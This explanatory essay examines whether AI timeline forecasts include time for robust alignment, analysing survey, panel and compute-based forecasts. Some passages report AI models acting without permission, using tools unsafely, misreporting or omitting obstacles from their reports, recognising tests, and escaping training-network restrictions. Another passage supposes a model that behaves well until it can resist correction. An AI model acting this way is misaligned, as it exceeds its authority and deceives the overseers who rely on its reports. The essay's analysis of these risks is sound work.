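# Do AI timeline forecasts include the time needed to make systems robustly aligned?

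## What a timeline forecast dates, and what alignment adds

AI timeline forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, such as doing most office work or carrying out AI research without human help. Alignment is the separate problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A system can be able to do a job before anyone has good grounds to trust it with that job, and the date in a forecast may refer to when the system becomes able or to when there are good grounds to trust it.

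### A capable model that stayed in the laboratory

OpenAI planned to launch a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. The model was meant for complex tasks with less human assistance, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. On 28 September the company announced that it would not release it. Internal tests had shown progress on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but a decline in other areas. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model would continue without asking the user for permission, sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done.

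People who agree on the facts can disagree about whether a timeline forecast came true, because they take it to be about different events. Suppose someone had predicted in 2024 that by October 2026 an AI system would be able to complete complex professional projects with little supervision, and suppose, for the sake of argument, that GPT-6.1 Astra could do so. An engineer inside OpenAI could say the prediction came true, since the system existed. A customer could say it didn't, since nobody outside the company could use it. A reader who had taken "able to complete projects" to include staying within the limits of the assignment would also say it didn't, and releasing the system would not by itself change that answer.

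### The parts of a forecast

A timeline forecast estimates when a particular event, called a milestone, will happen. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Other forecasters choose very different milestones, and this choice alone can move the date by decades.

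Forecasters then calculate when the milestone will be reached. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes a well-known example, the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Her milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated the cost of training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do. She then projected how quickly that cost would fall and how much developers would be able to spend, and dated the milestone to when they could afford the training. Karnofsky writes that the training would have cost something like a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices, while spending might eventually reach $1 trillion or more.

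A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the date depends on the assumptions. If spending stays at $1 trillion, the cost has to fall by a factor of a million, which takes about 20 halvings, since 2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million. If the cost halves every 18 months, it reaches $1 trillion after 30 years, in 2051. If it halves every 30 months, it gets there after 50 years, in 2071. (These halving times are invented for the example, and Cotra's model is much more detailed.) A forecaster who is unsure of the halving time can run the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from a plausible range, and count how often the milestone has arrived by each year. The counts give a probability distribution over dates. The calculation does not depend on what the trained system would do once it existed.

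Some assumptions in timeline forecasts never appear as numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, largely takes for granted that investment and technical progress will continue. It lists a technical plateau, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation as things that could break that assumption. The assumptions behind expert surveys are even harder to identify because respondents report only their final estimates. A reader cannot tell whether one person added three years for safety work and another added none.

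Forecasters usually summarise the distribution with a few percentiles. The median is the year by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have happened. The 10th percentile is the year by which they give it a 10% chance, and the 90th is the year by which they give it a 90% chance. Karnofsky reports the biological anchors result as a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The median is therefore about 2055, the 10th percentile is a little before 2036, and the 90th is after 2100. There would be no 90th percentile if the forecaster gave more than a 10% chance that the milestone never happens.

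The distribution is lopsided, with roughly two decades between the 10th percentile and the median and more than four between the median and the 90th. The most likely year in such a distribution is usually earlier than the median, so a median of 2055 does not mean that arrival is expected in 2055, and an arrival in 2040 would not have refuted the forecast. Forecasters also revise their medians. The AI Futures Project reported that one of its forecasters had moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

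### Alignment for usefulness and alignment for trust

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, distinguishes misalignment from mistakes. It calls a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, using "knowingly" broadly enough to include biases picked up in training. Its example is a system that gives confident answers which survive human checking, although the system has the information that they are wrong. An AI agent running a power grid, by contrast, might overload a transmission line by mistake because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. The paper lists better capabilities among the remedies for mistakes. Better capabilities don't fix the confident wrong answers and may make them harder to catch, because supervision becomes more difficult as a system's abilities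 increasingly exceed its overseer's.

Robust alignment means alignment that holds in new situations, under pressure and at higher capability, with good evidence that it does. Engineers in other fields would ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by data, that a system is safe. A clean test record is not enough by itself to make that case. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report for the model before GPT-6.1, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

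Some alignment is less demanding and is needed for a model to be useful at all. Forecasts based on measured performance include the time this alignment takes, at least for tasks like those tested. In a typical coding test, a model receives a faulty program and a request to fix it, and a script checks whether the repaired program works. To pass, the model has to follow the request, make an effort and keep going until the job is done. A model that had all the relevant knowledge but wandered off the subject or gave up halfway would fail. The score therefore reflects whatever work developers did to make the model cooperate, and a trend line through several years of scores includes the time that work took. Extending the trend to projects that last months assumes that this kind of alignment will be as easy to achieve for them.

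The alignment that would justify trusting a model with high stakes affects the score much less. The script checks whether the program runs, not whether the model opened files without permission. Overstepping can even raise the score, because a model that ignores a restriction has more ways to finish. GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to weigh making the model more persistent against keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. A test that counted only completed tasks would have recorded the gain in persistence but not any increase in those actions.

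Rare failures are a further difficulty because tests can easily miss them. If a model does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 tasks, a test of 500 tasks would show no such failure about 95% of the time (0.9999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.95). A company running a million tasks a day would see about 100 failures daily. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs roughly 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure. Even then, the inference works only if the test tasks resemble the real ones and the model behaves the same way in both.

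The last condition is in doubt for current models. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. But the newsletter Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's own report also found Astra much harder to monitor than earlier models and remarkably aware of being evaluated. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real work if the model can tell the two apart. Outlook Business reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has cautioned that gains in intelligence do not necessarily bring alignment.

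The two kinds overlap. A coding assistant that misreports what it has done is less useful as well as less trustworthy, because its user has to spend hours checking its work. This will matter more often as people hand over longer tasks, and a milestone defined by what companies actually do with AI will reflect some of it. But the measurements will mostly miss failures that are rare or that appear only when the model has real power to do damage.

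### Three dates

These distinctions give three dates for each level of capability. The capability date is when a system able to do the specified tasks first exists, whether or not anyone can trust it. The aligned date is when a robustly aligned system with that capability first exists. The release date is when a developer puts such a system into general use. Alignment time is the calendar time between the capability date and the aligned date.

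The other two dates cannot come before the capability date, because both require a system with the capability, but they can come in either order. In the sketch below, time runs from left to right.

```
Developer waits for proof    capability ------- aligned --- release
Developer releases first     capability --- release ------- aligned
Methods ready in advance     capability + aligned --------- release
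Proof never arrives          capability --- release ------------- >
```

The capability date for GPT-6.1 Astra's level was no later than 28 September 2026. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts this at nearly two months after the company scrapped the earlier model. If the successor is at least as capable, 17 November is the release date for that level. The aligned date remains open. According to OpenAI's summary of its own tests, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI judged these results good enough for release, but they fall well short of good evidence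 that the model's alignment will hold in new situations.

The aligned date is also vaguer than the other two. A release happens on a specific day, and a capability can at least be tested. What counts as "good evidence" depends on how much is at stake, and two careful people could look at the same test results and place the aligned date years apart.

Existing frameworks tend to leave out the time needed to align a system. Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of advanced AI into three stages: a capability first exists, it is deployed in widely used products, and it starts to have measurable effects on society. They find that most forecasting methods are meant to predict the first stage. None of the three stages requires the system to be aligned.

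### Which date a reader needs

A capability date marks when a danger or a benefit becomes possible. The danger can arise before release, because developers run their models internally, in training and in tests, before customers see them. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to work without internet access, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Someone defending a power grid against AI-assisted attack therefore needs the capability date, and would be wrong to add years to it for the difficulty of alignment, because an attacker doesn't need to wait for a trustworthy system.

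An aligned date is when people can safely use the capability for work where failure would be grave. A health ministry needs this date if it wants to know when AI could run a hospital's drug dispensing without a pharmacist checking each order. The date in a capability forecast may be too early. Some use can begin before the aligned date. Shah and colleagues describe a second line of defence, often called AI control, in which developers treat the system as an untrusted insider, watch what it does and restrict what it can reach. This allows a misaligned model to do some work, but developers have to supervise it.

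Much alignment research can be done before the capability date, so alignment could in principle add no time after it. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that powerful AI systems will arrive by 2030, so they favour mitigations that developers can add quickly to today's training process. They write that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees exist, but that it is unclear whether those will be ready in time.

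## How the definition of a finished system moves the date

Forecasters disagree about what a system has to do before they count a milestone as reached. Some require it to pass a set of tests, some require it to be capable of doing people's jobs, and some wait until customers can buy it. The amount of safety work included in a forecast depends on this choice, but forecasters usually don't mention that work.

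Suppose a company builds a model that does any office job better than the people who now hold it. Once in every few thousand assignments, the model takes a step that its user has forbidden and leaves it out of its report, and the company doesn't know how to stop this. The capability date has passed but the aligned date hasn't arrived, so whether a forecast of "AGI by this year" came true depends on which of the two it was predicting.

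| End point | What has to happen | Does the date count alignment time? |
|---|---|---|
| Able to pass a test | A system reaches a set score or completes a set demonstration | No, apart from the cooperation needed to finish the test |
| Able to do the work if adopted | A system could replace people at their jobs, whether or not anyone uses it | Partly, where misbehaviour makes the work worse |
| Announced | The developer makes the system's results public | No, an announcement adds only publicity |
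| In general use | Customers can buy the system and do | Partly, as much as the developer insists on before release |
| Having a stated effect on the economy | Output, jobs or growth change by a set amount | Partly, as much as users insist on before they hand over their work |
| Robustly aligned | The system has the capability, and there is good evidence that its alignment will hold | Yes |

The order is approximate. A company can announce test results for a system that couldn't do a job day to day. An untrustworthy system could still transform an economy, for instance if competition pushed firms to use it anyway. This is why the fifth row is marked "partly" even for transformative AI, which forecasters define by its impact.

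Milestones also differ in the level of ability they require, which is separate from their end point. Superintelligence requires far more ability than the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, but it doesn't require that anyone be able to trust the system. Small differences in wording can matter more than the level of ability. The Full Takeoff Model, a model of AI progress, forecasts when AI "could readily automate" some share of tasks, so it belongs in the second row. If it instead forecast when AI "has automated" those tasks, it would belong in the fourth or fifth.

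### Every task and every occupation

The best evidence on how much wording matters comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had published the year before at six leading venues for AI research. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. Each person saw only some of the questions, so some estimated when machines would be able to do all tasks, and others when machines would be able to do all occupations.

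*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts for two milestones. The milestone for tasks, "high-level machine intelligence", arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Combined, the 1,714 answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. The milestone for occupations, "full automation of labor", requires that in every line of work "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people do. Combined, the 774 answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2116.

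Both definitions excluded anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." A respondent who followed that instruction would ignore the years firms might take to buy the machines and any period in which a developer held back a finished system because it was unsafe. For example, OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra would not have changed the date under either definition.

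AI Impacts also asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as building a payment website from scratch. It called a task feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", and told respondents to ignore whether the lab would choose to. By that definition, a task can become feasible up to a year before any system does it.

The invented office model would probably count under the wording about tasks, at least for desk work. Human workers also break rules and hide it, so an employer might reasonably call the machine better. "Better than human workers" therefore implies some alignment, but only about as much as employers get from their staff. That may be far too little for a machine, because a fault in a model is present in every copy, whereas one bookkeeper's cheating leaves the others mostly unaffected.

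### What the 69-year gap measures

The survey excluded adoption from both questions, so the years between 2047 and 2116 are not an estimate of the time it takes to turn a capable system into a dependable one. Sarma and colleagues come close to reading them that way when they describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's wording. Some respondents may have thought about deployment anyway, but the published answers don't identify them.

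The definitions don't explain why the occupations date is later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. If a machine had to be trustworthy to replace a surgeon, it would also have to be trustworthy to perform the surgeon's tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap and that it may be a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently when it is worded differently.

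The two sets of questions differed in ways that could affect the answers. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had respondents name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

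Safety could plausibly have affected the gap between the two dates only through that assumption. A government ban on large training runs, imposed after an accident, might count as a major disruption to science. If so, people estimating the date for tasks had to exclude it, while people estimating the date for occupations could include it. But the second group could also include a war or an economic collapse, and AI Impacts did not ask what they had included.

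The gap widens at higher probabilities, which is a further reason for doubt. If respondents had added a fixed number of years of alignment work to a capability date, the gap would be the same at every probability. Instead it is ten years at the 10% mark (2027 and 2037) and 69 years at the 50% mark. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reproduced the published method and got an 80% chance by 2110 for tasks and by 2843 for occupations, a gap of 733 years. Very uncertain alignment times could produce a widening gap, but so could a group of people who think some jobs will never be fully automatable.

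Adamczewski found signs of such a group. For 2080 and 2100, the answers about occupations fall into two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. AI Impacts had fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average crosses 50% in 2116, which could happen even if few respondents themselves thought the probability was near 50% for that year.

The gap has also changed too fast for alignment to be a convincing explanation. It was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. It shrank by about a third between 2022 and 2023, but respondents' ratings of how hard the alignment problem is showed the same pattern in both years.

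### The same question asked two ways

Even within the question about tasks, the date depended on the form of the answer. AI Impacts gave half the respondents probabilities and asked for years ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"). It gave the other half years and asked for probabilities ("what is the chance within 20 years?"). Both groups were asked about the same milestone under the same definition, but Grace and colleagues report that the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) for people who supplied years and 34 years away (2057) for people who supplied probabilities. The 2047 date combines both groups' answers.

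The gap between tasks and occupations also appears in the unprocessed answers, so it isn't just a product of the curve fitting. According to Adamczewski, the median respondent asked about tasks gave a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent asked about occupations gave a 10% chance within 50 years.

Adamczewski prefers to treat both questions as measures of the same thing. He combines the answers, takes the median instead of the average, and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement and has very little confidence that using the median is. He also found that people cite the result for tasks, 2047, far more often than the later result for occupations.

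AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer round of the survey, from 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers answered in December 2024 and that the results came out in September 2026. The median for tasks was 2042, five years earlier than in 2023, and the median for occupations was 2098, 56 years after the one for tasks. Portfolio adds that 2,052 people replied, about 10% of those invited, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample. The answers also predate every model released in 2025 and 2026.

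### A panel that has to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions). It put a much more detailed definition to them between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

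- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that this system exists, rather than when it would arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this agreement would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median expert's year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

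These dates are not comparable with the AI Impacts medians until the condition is removed. An 80% chance of agreement before 2100, multiplied by a 50% chance of agreement by 2050 if it comes at all, leaves about a 40% chance by 2050. The same multiplication gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance would reach 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since it multiplies the medians of two separate answers.)

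Because the system must be "commercially available", the panel's date depends partly on when the developer decides to release it. The hypothetical office model would not count while the company kept it internal, however capable it was, but it could count as soon as the company sold it, even with its faults. The panel's date therefore includes only the safety work that the developer considers necessary before a sale, which might not be much if the developer is under pressure from competitors.

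A system could fail at one task in ten in every occupation and still meet the 90% threshold, and the failures could include the tasks where trust matters most. In a pharmacy, one of these could be the final check for dangerous drug combinations. The definition also requires most panelists to agree that the system outperforms a good professional. This might add some alignment time in practice, because panelists who had read about hidden rule-breaking might hesitate to agree. But the definition includes no instruction about hidden rule-breaking, and panelists could just as well judge only the finished work.

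The institute's definition is easier to meet than the AI Impacts one in some respects. It leaves out physical work, and it allows a machine to cost five times as much as a person, whereas AI Impacts required the machine to be cheaper. But the institute's date is later. The release requirement and the need for agreement may explain part of the difference, but the two groups also had different members and answered in different years, and no one can tell from the published results how much each factor contributed.

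Comparing two forecasts from the same panel avoids that problem. In the same weeks, the panelists also forecast a result on a test from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. They estimated when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, about two decades before their dates for AGI. Much of the difference comes from the level of ability required, since doing every desk job takes far more ability than completing eight-hour programming tasks. Some of it comes from the time between passing a test and selling a product that most experts recognise as AGI.

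### What Metaculus would accept

Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from anyone and combines them. Each question comes with resolution criteria, the conditions under which the site's staff will declare that the event has happened. On two long-running questions, users forecast when someone will have devised, tested and publicly announced a "weakly general" AI system and the "first general AI system", respectively. Both questions require a passed test and an announcement, the first and third end points in the table.

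| Ability | "Weakly general" AI | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on a set of ambiguous-pronoun puzzles, and at the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
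| Practical skill | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore its 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |

Each question requires a single system to do everything on its list. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed a forecast of 23 August 2028 for the weakly general system (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the general one (about 1,900). The general system's tougher tests, including a robotic one, make its date roughly four years later. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts on these two questions have fallen from about 50 years ahead to about five, even where the criteria include robotics.

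A system could be untrustworthy and still resolve both questions "yes", because none of the criteria covers what it does when nobody is scoring it. The longer Turing test requires only one successful demonstration, so a fault that appears once in several thousand assignments would almost certainly go unseen. Turing tests even reward a kind of deception, since the system passes by convincing a judge that it is a person.

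Metaculus requires the system to be unified enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on a test question or to report its progress while it plays or builds. The requirement is meant to rule out a bundle of separate programs that share a name. It doesn't test honesty, because a fluent but false explanation would satisfy it.

Someone has to run all the tests on one system and publish the results, which can push these dates later. A company with a commercial product may see little reason to train it to play an Atari game from 1984. The forecast date could therefore fall well after a system is capable of passing the tests, yet include no time for alignment.

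### Questions about trust

In these questions, AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus ask when an AI system will have some ability, be sold or be recognized. None of these milestones requires the system to be robustly aligned, or the developer to be able to show that it is safe to deploy. The closest are two questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey about whether people will be able to believe what AI systems say about themselves.

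AI Impacts asked 912 respondents whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able "to know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". Grace and colleagues report that 26% called this very unlikely (below 10%), 35% unlikely (10–40%), 20% an even chance, 15% likely and 5% very likely. AI Impacts asked a separate group of roughly 650 people how likely it was that in 2043 at least some state-of-the-art systems "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions". The median answer was an even chance (40–60%).

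That even chance in 2043 falls only four years before the survey's median for machines that can do every task, but this doesn't mean researchers expect alignment to be ready first. The systems that give trustworthy explanations in 2043 might be much weaker than the ones that can do every task, and the question required only that some exist. Honest explanation is also just part of alignment. A system could truthfully report that it had ignored an instruction, and the 2028 question explicitly did not require the decision itself to be correct.

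AI Impacts showed some respondents a summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell of how a capable system can pursue a badly specified goal to harmful extremes. Of the 1,274 who rated the difficulty of this problem, 57% called it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. AI Impacts did not ask how many years it would take to solve, so these ratings did not factor into any forecast date.

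A survey could obtain that number by asking the same people two questions: when a system will first be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and when such a system will first exist with strong evidence that it stays within its instructions. The difference between a person's two answers would be a direct estimate of alignment time. Both questions would need the same format, because supplying probabilities instead of years alone moved the date for tasks by 17 years.

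## The biological anchors forecast

Unlike the survey respondents, Ajeya Cotra published the whole calculation behind her forecast. She was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk, when she released her *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020. She warned that many of the numbers were still in flux. The report estimates when an AI project could obtain enough computation to train a "transformative model", a single model that would bring about transformative AI if people ran many copies of it.

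For each year Y, Cotra compares what the training would require with what a developer could pay for:

P(Y) = probability that C × a(Y) < S(Y) ÷ p(Y)

C is the computation needed with 2020 algorithms, and a(Y) is the fraction of C still needed in year Y, after algorithms have improved. S(Y) is the most anyone would spend on one training run that year, and p(Y) is the price of a unit of computation. Most of the forecast's uncertainty comes from C, because C is a very wide probability distribution, while the affordable amount of computation is a single number for each year.

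### Computation needed with 2020 algorithms

Cotra starts from the human brain because it shows that general intelligence is possible. She measures computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Filan, she explained her central estimate that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. This estimate assumes that each synapse (a connection between neurons) fires about once a second and does the equivalent of 1 to 10 FLOP each time.

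She then makes two adjustments. Human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, which raises the figure by roughly two orders of magnitude. A transformative model needn't do everything a brain does, which lowers it by one. That leaves 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, ten times the brain, and the central case follows in three steps:

1. **Size.** At one forward pass per second (a forward pass is one run of the network from input to output), each pass takes 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. Cotra assumes 1 to 100 FLOP per pass for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and her median is about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters.
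2. **Data.** She assumes that the data needed grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. Past language models set the scale, and the result is about 10<sup>13</sup> data points.
3. **Horizon.** Each data point takes H passes, so the total is 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> × H, or 10<sup>29</sup> × H FLOP.

H is the "effective horizon", or how long the model has to act before it gets useful feedback. Cotra measures it in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person would process in one second. H is about 1 for predicting the next word. If the model could learn only from projects lasting 12 days, H would be about a million and the total would be 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP.

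Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind safety paper, gave this version of the arithmetic in his summary of the forecast under Cotra's post. Cotra's own distributions centre on 10<sup>30</sup> × H. Shah suspects the tenfold difference is because he multiplied medians and she multiplied whole distributions.

Cotra did not know the right value of H or whether a brain-sized network was the right comparison, so she spread her probability over six "anchors". Each anchor is a different guess at which way of training a transformative model would take the least computation.

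| Anchor | What the training has to match | Centre (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network of the size above, with H from 1 to 1,000 | 10<sup>32</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with H from 1,000 to a million | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
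| Long horizon | The same network, with H from a million to a billion | 10<sup>37</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The weights are from Shah's summary. The centres are from a 2022 walk-through by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The walk-through gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon 20%.

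### What a developer could afford

Three trends make the required computation affordable over time. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, after a rapid rise, and that cost to double every two years from then on. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, based on what governments spent on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

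From 2025, these trends together multiply what a developer can train by about 2.5 each year (1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41). At that rate, a horizon a thousand times longer delays the date by nearly eight years, and by more once spending reaches its ceiling.

According to Epoch AI, the combined anchors give a probability of about 8% that the training is affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052. After varying the assumptions, Cotra called 2040 the most aggressive plausible median and 2080 the most conservative.

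### Where robustness and reliability come in

The formula has no term for time spent on alignment. If training an aligned model took more computation, the formula could include the extra computation, but the effect would be small. On the trends above, doubling the computation delays the date by about nine months, and multiplying it by ten delays it by about two and a half years. Years spent looking for an alignment method or testing whether it worked would not change the date at all, because computation would keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

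Cotra handled obstacles of this kind by judgment, after the calculation. According to Shah's summary of the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she gave three reasons why transformative AI might come later than the model's date:

- Developers also need data, training environments and human feedback. Cotra expected that these would not be the bottleneck but was far from certain.
- Problems tend to appear once someone works out a path in detail. Robustness and reliability are among the examples, alongside a possible breakdown of the scaling trends.
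- Regulation, a catastrophe or a loss of interest in AI could stall research.

Alignment is not on this list by name, though it overlaps with two of the items. Developers use human feedback to train models to behave as intended, and unreliable models are often misaligned.

Cotra also had reasons to expect an earlier date. Several specialised systems might transform the economy before one general model could, and so might a model that was superhuman at some things and poor at others. She guessed that these reasons roughly cancelled out the reasons to expect a later date, and rounded 2052 to 2050. The forecast therefore doesn't separately estimate the time needed for robustness and reliability. The published median would have been the same whether Cotra had allowed two years for this or ten, as long as the reasons for an earlier date offset it by a similar amount.

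She did not think they cancelled out equally well in every year. Researchers have less time to find a cheaper route before an early date, so she considered the model's probabilities too high for early years and too low for late ones. She told Filan that her uncertainty about considerations outside the model was large but smaller than the uncertainty inside it, where the estimates of C spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

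The forecast also excludes some delays by assumption. A reader commenting on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) quoted her as saying she had not modelled "the possibility of exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". A government moratorium on large training runs would be such an event. The reader added that if regulation delayed progress by 20 years, a forecast that assumed no such delay would have left out one of the most important factors.

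### An impact that needs deployment

In the interview with Filan, Cotra counted AI as transformative if it makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She deliberately left open what kind of system would do this.

Before an affordable training run leads to that outcome, someone has to decide to pay for it, the training has to work, and firms have to use copies of the model across the economy. Cotra uses the point at which the run becomes affordable as a proxy, and this comes before even the first end point in the earlier table, because a run can be affordable before anyone has done it.

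Cotra's target, transformative AI, includes some alignment time if firms will deploy a model widely only once they trust it, whereas the proxy doesn't. But she defined transformative AI by its impact partly to cover outcomes that were "intensely good or intensely bad", so a misaligned system could also meet the definition. Even a perfect forecast of transformative AI could therefore give a date before systems are robustly aligned.

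The Forecasting Research Institute has evidence that people give later dates for transformative AI itself than for the proxy in Cotra's model. Participants in a forecasting tournament called the XPT estimated some of the model's inputs and also gave their own dates for transformative AI. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their own dates were later than the ones the model produced from their inputs. Time for alignment could account for some of the difference, but so could slow adoption or doubt that enough computation produces transformative AI at all.

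### Whether a profitable system has to be aligned

Shah disagreed with Cotra's view that the reasons cancelled out. He argued that a developer has to make a model aligned, robust and reliable, at least if it wants to deploy the model and make money. He expected this to be easier in future than it was in 2020, partly because researchers would have done more work on it and partly because the models would be more capable. He also thought that a public backlash might delay deployment.

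If this were his only disagreement with Cotra, he would move the median from 2052 to 2055 or 2060 instead of rounding it down to 2050. The extra five to ten years after 2050 are not an estimate of alignment time alone, because they also cover the backlash and the problem of getting suitable data and environments, and they already allow for the reasons to expect an earlier date.

Shah's overall median was about 2055, but this figure doesn't show most of the adjustment because he also changed other assumptions. He gave more weight to short and medium horizons, which makes the date earlier, and expected developers to spend less, which makes it later. He also ignored the genome anchor.

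A commenter challenged the premise that a model has to be aligned to be profitable. The commenter argued that a company can profit from a model without robust alignment if it has a training signal that tracks money, such as trading profits or the time users spend on a site, and can limit its losses when the model misbehaves. A trading firm can limit its losses by letting the model control only part of its fund.

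Shah replied that he meant transformative systems, whose potential for harm almost certainly has no such limit. He didn't see how automated trading would have an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. It might if the trading system became a near-omniscient superintelligence while its builders believed that their losses were capped, but he found both conditions unlikely. The commenter answered that the argument didn't depend on what the builders believed. If such a firm led the field, more research without regard to safety might never look unprofitable before a catastrophe.

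The commenter is right that a company can earn money from a model long before anyone has good evidence that it is robustly aligned. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-6.2 Astra despite its mixed results on alignment tests. Customers can check the model's work and keep it away from anything critical, much as the trading firm limits its stake. But such a cap protects only the firm's money, not the people outside the firm whom the model might harm, so the firm's profits can keep rising while the wider risk grows.

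Shah's argument is more convincing for the kind of economy in Cotra's target. Growth ten times faster would probably require models to run factories, laboratories and power networks with few people checking them. Owners couldn't limit their losses to a small stake, so they would have reason to wait for better evidence. However, they would have reason to fix only the failures they notice or fear. A model that behaved well until it controlled enough to resist correction would look profitable throughout, so the demand for economic value would not delay it.

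### Cotra's later dates

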